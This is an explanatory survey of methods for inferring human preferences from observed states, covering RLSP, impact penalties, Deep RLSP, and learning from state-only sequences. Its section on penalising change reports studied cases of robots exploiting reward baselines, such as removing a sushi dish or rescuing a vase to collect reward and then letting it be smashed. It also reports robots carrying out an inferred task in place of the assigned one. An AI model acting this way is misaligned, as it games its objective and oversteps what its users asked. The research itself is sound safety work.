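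In the apple room, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to work out the task. The room has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice began and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative one on apples left on trees, and a small positive one on carrying an apple, and the robot harvested apples. The two penalties could not produce this behavior, because a penalty can only subtract reward and a robot with no other reward does best by doing nothing. The result shows that RLSP can discover a task, which penalties were not designed to do.

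The battery room is a better test of the difference. The train can no longer break, but it stops after ten time steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries, and the robot finds one battery and a running train. The true reward is for a running train and for being at the purple door. The specified reward includes both in the easy version but only the door in the hard version. RLSP solved both versions, and its robot waited at the door except when delivering the battery. Neither penalty solved the hard version, because both count using a battery as damage.

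In the battery room, RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice dislikes batteries. This is almost impossible to distinguish from wanting the train to run by looking at the state, because the same act satisfied both preferences. The robot behaved well with this reward because the room had a train. In a house with spare batteries and no train, the same weights would reward it for throwing the batteries away.

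### Where Alice started

RLSP failed in the last room, where the vase stands well away from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. It inferred a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

The arithmetic from the earlier example explains the failure. Suppose Alice would have to go out of her way to break the vase, lowering her reward by 5. If she is indifferent to broken vases, the vase stays whole with probability 0.993. If a broken vase has a reward of −3 for her, the probability is 0.9997. Finding the vase whole therefore favours the second hypothesis by only 1.006 to 1. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that she breaks the vase only in possible pasts where she takes a long detour, and these contribute little to the likelihood.

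Shah and colleagues then reran all the tests without giving RLSP the starting state, so it had to treat every state as an equally likely start. This time the robot did not break the far-away vase. Some of the possible pasts now began at the purple door, where the shortest path to Alice's goal goes through the vase. If one start in ten is like this and the other nine are as before, the odds rise to about 1.07 to 1. The evidence is still weak, but a slightly negative weight can be enough to change the robot's path.

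Shah and colleagues say that knowing the starting state led RLSP to overfit to a few trajectories. The success can also be read less favorably. When RLSP knew where Alice began, it correctly inferred that the intact vase was almost no evidence of her wishes. It did better without that knowledge because it gave some probability to pasts that had not happened, and in this room that error made it more cautious.

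In the other rooms, an unknown start changed the weights without changing the robot's success:

- The weight on broken vases became less negative, because in many of the pasts Alice never came near one. The weight on carpets fell to almost zero, which is right, since many of the new pasts cross no carpet.
- The weight on apples in the basket shrank, because one or two of them might have been there already.
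- In the battery room, RLSP acquired a tiny positive weight on the train losing charge. It had to allow for pasts in which the train began nearly flat and Alice let it stop while she had a battery to hand.

### How long Alice had been there

Shah and colleagues also gave RLSP wrong values for the horizon and measured how well the robot did. They left the starting state unknown in this test, because with a wrong horizon a known start often can't lead to the observed state.

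Performance fell when the assumed horizon was too short. One or two actions could serve many different goals, so even an observer who knew exactly what Alice had done would be unsure why she had done it.

When the assumed past was too long, RLSP still learned what the robot shouldn't do, but it got worse at learning what the robot should do, because a longer past makes everything Alice did look rarer. Picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that she didn't want apples much, whereas if she broke no vases in that time, she still seems to have been careful.

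A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that picking an apple costs Alice 1 in effort and earns her $u$, and treat each chance to pick one as a separate choice. If she had four chances and took two of them, the best-fitting value is $u = 1$, where picking and not picking are equally attractive. If the observer thinks she had 100 chances, she took 2% of them, and the best fit is $u \approx -2.9$. She now appears to dislike having apples in the basket and to have picked two by mistake. (RLSP's prior would pull this value back towards zero.)

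The method had a different problem in the battery room. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have left the train idle until the 98th before putting the battery in, and hardly any reward function would explain that.

Even with a wrong horizon, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone, so Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP does no harm. They add that this may be true only of their gridworlds, since people in real life make long plans and an observer sees only part of them. RLSP assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives. If the robot starts work the day before she moves house, it will find boxes everywhere and may infer that she prefers her home that way.

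Another reason for caution about long horizons is that none of the tests included a vase that had survived by luck. Alice cared about every vase in these rooms, so assuming a longer past could only strengthen a correct conclusion. With a vase that had survived by luck, assuming too long a horizon would produce the same false confidence as in the earlier example, where the observer assumed five crossings instead of one.

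Shah and colleagues varied only two assumptions about Alice's past, the starting state and the horizon. In every test, RLSP assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational, and the room was in a state that fitted the true reward. The vases she wanted intact were intact, and the train she wanted running was running. So the results don't show what RLSP infers from a room that Alice has left in a worse state than she wanted. If she had tripped over a vase and broken it, RLSP would treat the broken vase as evidence that she didn't care about vases, and the robot would have little reason to avoid breaking another.

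### Penalising change or inferring preferences

Penalties on change are based on the same observation as RLSP, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes will be for the worse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe such a penalty as a coarse approximation to everything the designer wants outside the task. The designer doesn't have to work out what people want, but the penalty also discourages changes people would welcome. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that is asked for coffee and goes out to buy a cup, because making one would affect the water and the coffee machine.

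Krakovna and colleagues answer this by comparing a robot that could break a vase to save a few steps with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so both are penalized. If the penalty is the right size, the large task reward for the omelette outweighs it but the benefit of saving a few steps does not, so the robot breaks the eggs and leaves the vase intact.

This works as long as someone has specified a reward for the change. In the hard battery room nobody has, so nothing offsets the penalty for using the battery, and no choice of $\mu$ helps. A small $\mu$ lets the robot ignore the train, and a large one keeps it from using the battery. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant, where an AI system is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste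 over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A heavier penalty shuts the plant down, and a lighter one still risks toxic waste. They also warn that the range of useful penalties can be very narrow, so a designer who starts with a high penalty and lowers it step by step may go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues show that comparing each state with the starting state gives a robot in a sushi restaurant an incentive to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. The robot that stepped on the toy train had the same kind of incentive. Shah and colleagues tested a comparison with a world in which the robot had never acted, which can lead a robot to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues remove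 both incentives by comparing each state with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. That change would not have solved the hard battery room, because using up a battery is still irreversible.

RLSP can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one only when Alice's past actions reveal the difference. It is biased towards leaving things as they are. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even though she may have bought the robot to tidy up. RLSP also misses preferences that people haven't had to act on. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they care about it.

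The apple and battery rooms raise the opposite worry, that the robot will do too much. Shah and colleagues count both as successes, but they question whether it is desirable for a robot to infer tasks from its surroundings, because it may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

Penalties also serve a different purpose from RLSP, since their designers hope to rule out disasters whatever people value. RLSP gives up that independence from human values so that the robot can still do useful things. It offers no guarantee against disaster, so it can't simply replace a penalty. Comparing the two in the sushi restaurant or on the conveyor belt with the vase would also be unfair, because nobody has lived in those gridworlds and arranged them to their liking, and RLSP has nothing to learn from without such a history.

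### When the two rewards conflict

Adding the inferred reward to the specified one was a stopgap, since the two are bound to conflict. Shah and colleagues compared it with using a prior centred on the specified reward. The two methods performed very similarly in the vase, train and battery rooms, though addition did slightly better.

Adding the two rewards has a weakness that these rooms did not expose. When the rewards disagree, the scale of the RLSP weights, which the prior largely sets, can determine which one prevails. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a conflict is evidence that at least one of the rewards rests on a bad assumption, so the robot should become less certain about what Alice wants.

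Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a range of candidate rewards. It simulates behaviour that follows the inferred reward and behaviour that follows the specified one, then runs inverse reinforcement learning on the mixture as if one person had produced all of it. Varying the proportions gives the range. They prove that a robot that follows any reward in the range earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. If both originals are wrong in the same way, MIRD's candidate rewards are wrong in that way too.

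RLSP was tested in a simulated kitchen where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be reversed. In one test the kitchen already contained a cake, and RLSP inferred a reward weight of about 0.1 on cakes and almost nothing on the rest. The specified reward also favoured cake, and the robot baked another one with six of the seven methods compared.

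In a harder test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues set both rewards by hand, giving toast a weight of 1 and cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The sensible course is to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. Adding the two rewards would favour toast. The stronger reward overrode the weaker one least often with MIRD and a close variant, although the robot occasionally did nothing.

Another option is to treat the specified reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the environment they wrote it for, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) do in *Inverse Reward Design*. RLSP could use the result as its prior. But inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real world, while RLSP assumes a single environment where Alice has been living all along.

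Part of the conflict arises because RLSP doesn't separate Alice's task from her lasting preferences. A robot that adopts her whole reward is drawn to the black door, where she was going, as well as to the purple one. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into her task and the things she wants left alone, so that the robot can adopt only the second part. A single state left by one person gives little basis for that split. Several people doing different tasks in the same house would give more, because anything they all took care to avoid is probably not part of anyone's task. If a conflict remains, Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot ask Alice.

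## Does the method work in larger, continuous environments?

RLSP computes its gradient by visiting every state of the room. This is feasible when a state is a square on a grid and the condition of a few objects, but a walking robot has joint angles and speeds that can take any value. The state of one popular simulated robot, a two-legged "cheetah", consists of 17 such numbers. Even with each number rounded to one of ten values, RLSP would have to visit 100 million billion states for every update of the weights.

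*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan, 2021) describes Deep RLSP, an extension of the method to larger, continuous environments. It samples likely pasts instead of adding up all possible ones. In one example, a simulated cheetah is balancing on its front leg. Very few behaviors end in that pose, so an observer who sees it can infer that balancing was probably the aim.

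### Simulating backwards

Simulating forwards, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did, won't work in a continuous environment, because the chance that a run ends in exactly the observed state is zero. Deep RLSP instead starts from the observed state and works backwards, using two neural networks:

- The inverse policy, $\pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1})$, predicts which action the demonstrator has just taken.
- The inverse dynamics model, $\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, predicts the state in which the demonstrator took it.

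Alternating between the two gives a past of any length.

The inverse policy depends on the reward, so Deep RLSP has to keep retraining it as the reward weights change. For example, a cheetah in mid-air has probably just pushed off from the ground if the current weights favour running, but is more likely to be toppling over if they favour lying down. The inverse dynamics depend mainly on physics, so Deep RLSP can learn them from any record of the robot moving. But earlier states are harder to predict than later ones. A robot lying motionless on the floor could have fallen in many ways, and the network can predict only one of them.

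### Turning the pasts into a reward

Deep RLSP then simulates forwards. It takes the state where a simulated past begins, runs the best policy it has for the current weights from there, and compares the features of the two trajectories:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

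Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of features, written $f(s)$ earlier. Suppose the observer sees a running cheetah, and one feature measures forward speed. Over a simulated past of five states, the speeds might add up to 20. The current policy still barely moves forward, and its speeds from the same start add up to 2. The gradient for this weight is 18, so the weight rises and the next policy runs faster. When the policy's total reaches 20, the gradient is zero and the weight stops changing.

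This is the simpler gradient from the earlier discussion of luck. The exact gradient adds a correction for every step:

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')\big] - \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \Big).$$

Each term of the correction is the features the demonstrator could expect after choosing an action, minus those it could expect once the result was known. Deep RLSP leaves the correction out because estimating it would take extra simulations at every step of every past trajectory. This makes no difference for the simulated robots, where each action has only one possible result and the correction is therefore zero.

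The omission could matter in a house. If Alice is equally likely to take the careless route, which breaks the vase half the time, or the careful one, which never does, an observer who finds the vase intact and doesn't know her route should put the probability that she was careful at two thirds. The exact gradient is then $\tfrac{2}{3}(-0.25) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.25) \approx -0.08$. Without the correction it is −0.25, so the observer infers three times as much care from the intact vase as the evidence supports.

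### Why the reward still needs features

Deep RLSP learns its features from unlabeled recordings of the robot moving about, so nobody has to write them by hand. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each state into a short list of numbers and a decoder is trained to rebuild the state from that list. The encoder's output is $\phi(s)$.

Without the features, a neural network trained to score states directly from one observation would learn to reward only being in exactly that state, since no reward for running or balancing could explain the observation better. A gridworld reward with a separate weight for every state would have the same problem.

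Deep RLSP avoids learning a reward that singles out the observed state because it trains the encoder before using that state. The observed state can then change only the weights on the encoder's features, and each weight applies to every state that has the feature. More observations would also help, since a reward that singles out one state explains a thousand different states badly.

The learned features may also omit things people care about, because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the state. Little information can be lost when the state is seventeen numbers describing a robot's body. But in a camera image of a living room, a small vase takes up very few pixels, so the encoder could drop it, and the reward could then not take the vase into account.

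Even with suitable features, the inferred reward favours the observed state. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. To address it, Shah treats the inferred reward as a prior belief about a reward that only the person knows, and has the robot update that belief through further interaction.

### The training loop

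Put together, the procedure looks like this:

1. Let the robot move at random and record its states and actions.
2. Train the encoder and the inverse dynamics model on this record.
3. Train a policy that does well under the current reward weights.
4. Run that policy and train the inverse policy on what it does.
5. Simulate backwards from the observed state for $T$ steps, then forwards from where each past begins.
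6. Move the weights by the difference in features and go back to step 3.

Lindner and Shah use soft actor-critic for step 3. This reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes the maximum-causal-entropy objective, so Deep RLSP makes the same assumption as RLSP about how the demonstrator behaves.

The horizon $T$ starts small and grows during training. The weights are almost arbitrary at first, so an inverse policy based on them can't reliably predict what the demonstrator did a hundred steps earlier. Errors also build up, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Simulated pasts of only one or two steps can't be far off, and training on them first gives the weights reasonable values before the simulation goes further back.

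Deep RLSP takes a lot of computation, since each new set of weights requires more reinforcement learning and a retrained inverse policy, but it saves human effort. Lindner and Shah compare it with a method that learns a reward from people's judgements of pairs of video clips. That method needed 750 comparisons to teach the cheetah to run forwards, while Deep RLSP needs none. However, Deep RLSP does need a simulator to run the policy forwards. Robotics researchers have one for the cheetah, but nobody has one that models both Alice and her house.

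### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers commonly compare reinforcement learning algorithms. For each task, an expert policy was first trained on the true reward. Deep RLSP then used one or a few states from that policy to infer a reward and learn its own policy.

| Task | States observed | Expert's score | Deep RLSP's score | Share of expert's score |
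|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forwards | 10 | 13,236 | 6,917 | 52% |
| Hopper (version with a penalty) | 10 | 3,363 | 2,998 | 89% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1 | 1,000 | 303 | 30% |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. In the pendulum task, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. These scores average only three training runs each, with wide errors, so the percentages are rough. Still, the running robot started with no information about its task and reached about half the expert's score, so it clearly learned something from ten states. The pendulum result is odd because the pendulum is by far the simplest of the three machines.

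The running results are harder to interpret because a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, can score higher than Deep RLSP. It is one of the ablations, or stripped-down versions of Deep RLSP, that the researchers tested to see which parts mattered. It does not simulate the past and only rewards the robot for resembling the observed state. With one observed state of a cheetah running backwards, AverageFeatures scored 12,443 and the full method scored 5,730.

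The likely explanation is that a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as positions. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that this makes the task "a little easier than it sounds". If the observed state includes a high backward speed, rewarding a robot for resembling that state in effect rewards it for running backwards, and the robot doesn't need to know how the cheetah got there. AverageFeatures is close to the "be in this state" reward that the learned features were meant to prevent. It works here because the state to be copied includes motion, but in Alice's house the same reward would favor leaving everything where it was.

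The scores on the running task show that a single state can contain enough information to recover a behaviour, but they are weak evidence that simulating the past is what recovers it. The simulation seems to have lowered the scores here, perhaps because errors in the backward networks carried over into the reward, although with three runs per method some of the gap could be due to chance.

### Skills that have no reward function

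The cheetah balancing on one leg is a better test of the simulation. Nobody had written a reward for this skill or for jumping, the other skill in this part of the study. The demonstrations came from DADS, an algorithm that discovers distinct behaviours without being given a task. Deep RLSP was again given one or a few states and had to reproduce the skill.

The full method came close to the original behaviour, but none of its ablations did. Resemblance to the observed state might not be enough here because a cheetah can't hold a single balanced pose for long. It has to keep correcting itself, which takes it through a range of nearby poses. The observed state is just one of these, and simulated pasts can supply some of the others.

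There was no true reward to score the results against, so Lindner and Shah judged them by watching videos. They acknowledge that the cheetah's head sometimes touches the ground and that it "doesn't seem particularly good at balancing", though it has learned the broad outline of the skill. Watching videos is enough to tell whether a robot balances or falls over, but not to measure how accurate the learned reward is.

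Deep RLSP had mixed results against generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard way of copying an expert. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner when that network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. GAIL was designed for records that include actions, so Deep RLSP does reasonably well to compete with it at all from so few states. But the results give no general reason to prefer Deep RLSP for copying a skill.

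### What the tests took for granted

None of these tests used a demonstrator that performed badly. The running, hopping and pendulum states came from policies trained on the same reward used to score the result, so the assumption of near-optimal behaviour held by construction. For the balancing and jumping skills, the DADS policy's behaviour was by definition the target. But a person who tries to balance may fall over, and an observer who arrives afterwards would find them on the floor. Deep RLSP has no way to identify this as a failure, so it would search for a reward that explains lying on the floor.

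The tests also differed from the problem that RLSP was designed for. As Lindner and Shah point out, the "human" and the "robot" in the MuJoCo experiments were the same, unlike Alice and her robot, so the robot could use the policy that Deep RLSP had inferred for the demonstrator. These experiments therefore tested skill copying, and a reward with the carpet mistake could have received a perfect score.

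The MuJoCo tasks all tested whether simulated robots could learn what to do, and none included a vase to avoid. Information about what to do is also what RLSP lost first in the gridworlds when the assumed horizon was wrong. Shah argues in his dissertation, based on a theoretical analysis, that a single state is particularly well suited to showing what a robot should leave unchanged. Lindner and Shah call Deep RLSP "very promising" for learning constraints such as not breaking the vase, but they had not yet tried using it for this.

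They also expected their simple encoder and backward models to be inadequate for much larger environments or real robots. They hoped to benefit from progress in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. Better predictions would help with the backward simulation, but the observer couldn't use them to determine whether the demonstrator had behaved well.

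### Fewer samples and no fixed horizon

A later method also works backwards from a single state but corrects for sampling errors. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to model how people interpret a snapshot of someone in the middle of doing something. They noticed that computer graphics had already solved a similar problem. To render a scene, a program has to add up the light from every path from a lamp to the camera. Few paths from a lamp reach the camera, so the program starts at the camera and traces the light backwards.

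Their method does the same with an agent on its way to an unknown goal $g$. If $x$ is the state in the snapshot, its likelihood is

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} \sum_{\text{futures}} \frac{p(\text{start})\; p(\text{past} \mid g)\; p(\text{future} \mid g)}{\text{length of past} + \text{length of future}}.$$

The denominator reflects the assumption that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any point of the journey. The sum includes pasts of every length, so the observer doesn't have to choose a horizon. It also includes futures, so the agent need not have finished. Both changes remove assumptions that caused problems for RLSP.

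To extend a past by one step, the method samples a previous state, favouring those likely to have led to the current one, and then reweights the sample. Suppose an agent could have come from either of two squares, and would have stepped from them to the current square with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the exact total is 1. If the method picks each square half the time, it gives them weights of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, which average 1. If it picks the first square more often, that square gets a smaller weight and the average is still 1, but individual samples vary less. At each step the method also stops with a fixed probability, and it compensates for the pasts it cuts short by giving more weight to those that continue. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the method chooses previous states crudely. Deep RLSP has no such reweighting, so a mistake in its inverse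 policy carries over into its gradient estimate.

In the 7 × 7 rooms with the cookie crumbs, Lopez-Brau and colleagues had simulated more than 300,000 paths for each goal, starting at the doors and discarding those that missed the observed square. Chandra and colleagues got comparable results with 10 paths. They also tried harder puzzles. In one, the agent needs the right key to open a door and reach a gem. In another, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the observer has to infer the word from the blocks left on the table.

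Each method's error was the distance between its 10-sample estimate and a 1,000-sample estimate from the new method, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (complete disagreement). When the agent in the key puzzle held no key, the new method's error was 0.11 and the older method's was 0.41. For the blocks, the errors were 0.36 and 0.99, so 10 samples from the new method gave a useful but uncertain answer there. When the reference was instead 10,000 samples from the older method, the errors in the key puzzle were 0.41 for the new method and 0.67 for the older one, a smaller gap. In each of three experiments, 200 people judged the same kinds of snapshots, and their answers correlated strongly with the model's.

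One of the additional examples comes closer to inferring preferences. A student leaves home to buy lunch and can't see which food truck has parked behind a wall. The snapshot shows the student near the wall, heading back towards a Korean truck, with a Lebanese truck on the far side. The model infers that the student's favourite is Mexican food, and that the student went to look for it, was disappointed and turned back. The model can explain the detour because it infers beliefs and preferences together, whereas an observer who ignored what the student knew would have trouble explaining it.

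This method handles a large number of possible pasts much better than a large number of possible rewards. It computes a separate likelihood for each candidate goal, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals. That is manageable for three gems, but continuous weights on vases, carpets and trains allow infinitely many candidates. Like RLSP, the method assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent.

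In Chandra and colleagues' only continuous example, a pole balanced on a cart, the observer infers motion, not reward. The observer knows that the controller is trying to keep the pole upright, and sees the positions of the cart and pole but not their velocities. If the pole has nearly fallen to one side, the observer infers that it is falling fast and that the cart is moving quickly to get back under it. In Deep RLSP, by contrast, the velocities are given and the goal is unknown. A photograph of a stranger's robot would show neither the velocities nor the goal, though two successive video frames would give approximate velocities.

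## How is a reward learned from sequences of states, such as video?

A sequence of states shows the order of events, which an observer with a single state has to guess. In the earlier case, Alice crosses the room five times and the observer then finds the vase broken. This favours the hypothesis that she is indifferent ($w = 0$) over the hypothesis that she minds ($w = -3$) by 2.1 to 1. Suppose instead that a camera films all five crossings and shows her going round the vase four times, then walking into it on the fifth. With the same choice probabilities as before, this sequence has a probability of $0.27^4 \times 0.73 \approx 0.004$ if she is indifferent and $0.88^4 \times 0.12 \approx 0.07$ if she minds. The odds are now about 19 to 1 that she minds. Someone indifferent to the vase is very unlikely to make four detours, so she probably broke it by accident.

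The film also shows where Alice started and how long she was there, both of which RLSP has to assume. But it still doesn't record her actions, and the observer still needs a behavioural model to infer her wishes from her movements.

### Summing out the actions

An observer who sees a sequence of states knows the states before and after each action, and so can sum over the possible actions at each step separately. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, this takes 100 terms. If the observer saw only a single state, 95 trillion action sequences might have led to it.

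Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences*, use this to fit a policy without seeing any actions. For a policy that depends only on the current state, the probability that the demonstrator took action $a$ at time $t$ is

$$p(a \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_t)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a')},$$

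and the gradient of the log-likelihood is the ordinary one, averaged over these probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0, \dots, s_T \mid \theta) = \sum_{t} \sum_{a} p(a \mid s_t, s_{t+1})\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s_t).$$

Suppose Alice is equally likely to take the careful route, which never breaks the vase, and the careless one, which breaks it half the time. The film skips a few seconds and then shows her on the far side with the vase whole. As before, the probability that she was careful is two thirds. The gradient raises the score of the careful route by the difference between this probability and its probability under the policy, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If the film had shown her taking the careful route, the difference would have been 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the gap in the film makes the update two thirds smaller.

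Qin and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history of states. In one test, the learner had to follow smooth cubic curves, as a car might to keep its passengers comfortable. The next step along such a curve depends on the slope and how the slope is changing, which the learner can work out from earlier positions but not from the current position alone. On simulated robots, the method was competitive with methods that had access to the actions.

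Qin and colleagues also prove that fitting the policy amounts to maximising a reward, which for each transition is the log-probability that the fitted policy would produce it. If Alice goes round the vase in 80% of crossings and breaks it in the rest, a detour has a reward of $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ and a breakage has a reward of $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$. These numbers measure how common each event was, not how much she minded it. When Qin and colleagues reused their model to reach given goals, it copied steps that the goals didn't require, which psychologists call over-imitation.

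To learn Alice's own reward, an observer has to derive her policy from candidate reward weights by planning, as RLSP does. The gradient then gives weights on vases and doors that a robot can reuse elsewhere, if Alice was roughly Boltzmann-rational. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) applies the same idea to recordings in which the demonstrator is sometimes out of sight. The gaps may contain informative choices, so instead of ignoring them, the method sums over what might have happened in them and returns a reward.

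### Filling in the missing actions

Instead of summing over actions, a learner can guess each one and then treat the guesses as data. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, do this with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts an action from the states before and after it:

1. The robot moves at random and records its states and actions.
2. It trains the inverse dynamics model on this record.
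3. It applies the model to the demonstrator's states and keeps the most likely action at each step.
4. It trains a policy to take those actions in those states. This last step is ordinary behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions by supervised learning.

The robot can then try the policy, add the new experience to its record and repeat. Because the first two steps come before any demonstration, the robot can explore somewhere safe and reuse the same model for many tasks.

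The method produces a policy but no reward. It assumes that the demonstrator's actions are worth copying and that the robot can perform them, but nothing about why the demonstrator acted. An observer could get a reward by giving the completed record to an ordinary IRL algorithm, but any wrong guesses in the record would be included.

When several actions can produce the same transition, the robot's guesses about which one was taken depend on how it explored. A robot that tries the careful and careless routes equally often learns that a whole vase means "careful" with probability two thirds, so it labels every such crossing as careful. If Alice takes the careful route only 10% of the time, the correct probability is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) \approx 18\%$, and the robot would greatly overestimate how often she is careful.

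Burnwal and colleagues also point out that, as in all behaviour cloning, a small error can take the robot into states the demonstrator never visited, where it hasn't learned what to do. The approach is still in use, and *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) takes it as a starting point. When the demonstrator has a different body, some transitions may be impossible for the robot, so one method in Burnwal and colleagues' survey trains the inverse dynamics model to output "None" for those transitions and drops the demonstrations that the robot can't follow.

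A state sequence also shows what is possible in an environment, whatever the demonstrator wanted. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) uses sequences only for this purpose. Its learner already knows its own reward and watches a more experienced "mentor" to learn where actions can lead and which states are worth exploring. It never infers the mentor's reward, which may differ from its own.

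### Training a discriminator on transitions

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) adapts GAIL, which rewards a learner for fooling a second network, the discriminator. The adapted method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator pairs of successive states instead of states with actions.

Suppose a demonstrator passes the vase on the left in 75% of crossings and on the right in 25%, while the learner starts with 50% each. For a pass on the left, a fully trained discriminator gives a probability of $D = 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6$ that the pass came from the demonstrator. Burnwal and colleagues derive a common reward from this probability, $\ln D - \ln(1 - D)$. A pass on the left then earns 0.41 and a pass on the right earns −0.69, so the learner goes left more often. Once it does so in 75% of crossings, the discriminator can't distinguish it from the demonstrator,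 so $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero on both sides.

So the reward disappears when the learner succeeds, and a new robot trained from scratch on the final reward would have no reason to prefer the left. GAIfO's reward is only a training signal, even though Torabi and colleagues derive the method from an IRL problem. That problem is to find a cost that is lower for the demonstrator than for any other policy, which treats the demonstrator's behaviour as the best available.

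The discriminator needs pairs of states because single states don't show direction. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert who walks clockwise round a circle and a learner who walks anticlockwise. Both spend the same share of their time at every point, so the discriminator can tell them apart only from pairs of states.

GAIfO performed about as well as methods that had access to the demonstrator's actions. The same approach can also work when the demonstrator's body differs from the learner's. *AMP* (2021) trains simulated characters on motion clips. If a human actor performed a clip, the character may be physically unable to reproduce some of its transitions. The discriminator still gave a useful signal for a wide range of movements, because the character can get closer to the clips without matching them exactly.

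### Matching the states visited

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) designed *f-IRL* to learn a reward that still works after training. It compares the share of time the demonstrator spends in each state, $\rho_E(s)$, with the learner's share, $\rho_\theta(s)$. Each round trains a maximum-entropy policy on the current reward, estimates the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$ for the states the learner visits, and then adjusts the reward to bring the two distributions closer.

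There are several ways to measure the distance between the distributions. For one of them, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gradient of the distance $L$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{\alpha T}\, \text{cov}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big),$$

where the covariance runs over the learner's trajectories. To reduce the distance, the method raises the reward of states that tend to occur on trajectories where the demonstrator spends more time than the learner.

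In the vase example, the demonstrator passes on the left in 75% of crossings. Suppose the reward is $\theta$ for passing on the left and zero for passing on the right, and each crossing is a single step with $\alpha = 1$. At first the ratios are 1.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right, the covariance is 0.25, and $\theta$ rises. It stops at $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, where the learner also goes left 75% of the time. The discriminator's reward was zero at this point, but $\theta$ stays at 1.1, so a new learner trained on it would also go left in 75% of crossings.

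Ni and colleagues tested this by training new policies from scratch on rewards inferred from one demonstration. On four simulated robots, the policies earned between 82% and 102% of the demonstrator's return. An older maximum-entropy method, which also produces a lasting reward, reached 79–96%. In a harder test, they used the reward inferred from a four-legged "ant" running forwards to train an ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. That ant earned a return of 141, while a policy copied directly from the healthy ant earned −30. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the inferred reward still worked on the new body but produced less than half as much return as the true one.

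The method assumes that the demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and the demonstrators in these tests were policies trained on the true reward until they stopped improving. The method also ignores the order of states, so it would not distinguish the clockwise and anticlockwise walkers unless the state included their velocity.

### Working from a summary

Sometimes only a summary of a sequence is available, such as the duration of a commute. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski treat the summary as the output of a known function of the full path. A video without recorded actions counts as such a summary, and so does a single final state. They point out that people often have only summaries because detailed records are expensive, privacy rules forbid releasing them, or an opponent is hiding them.

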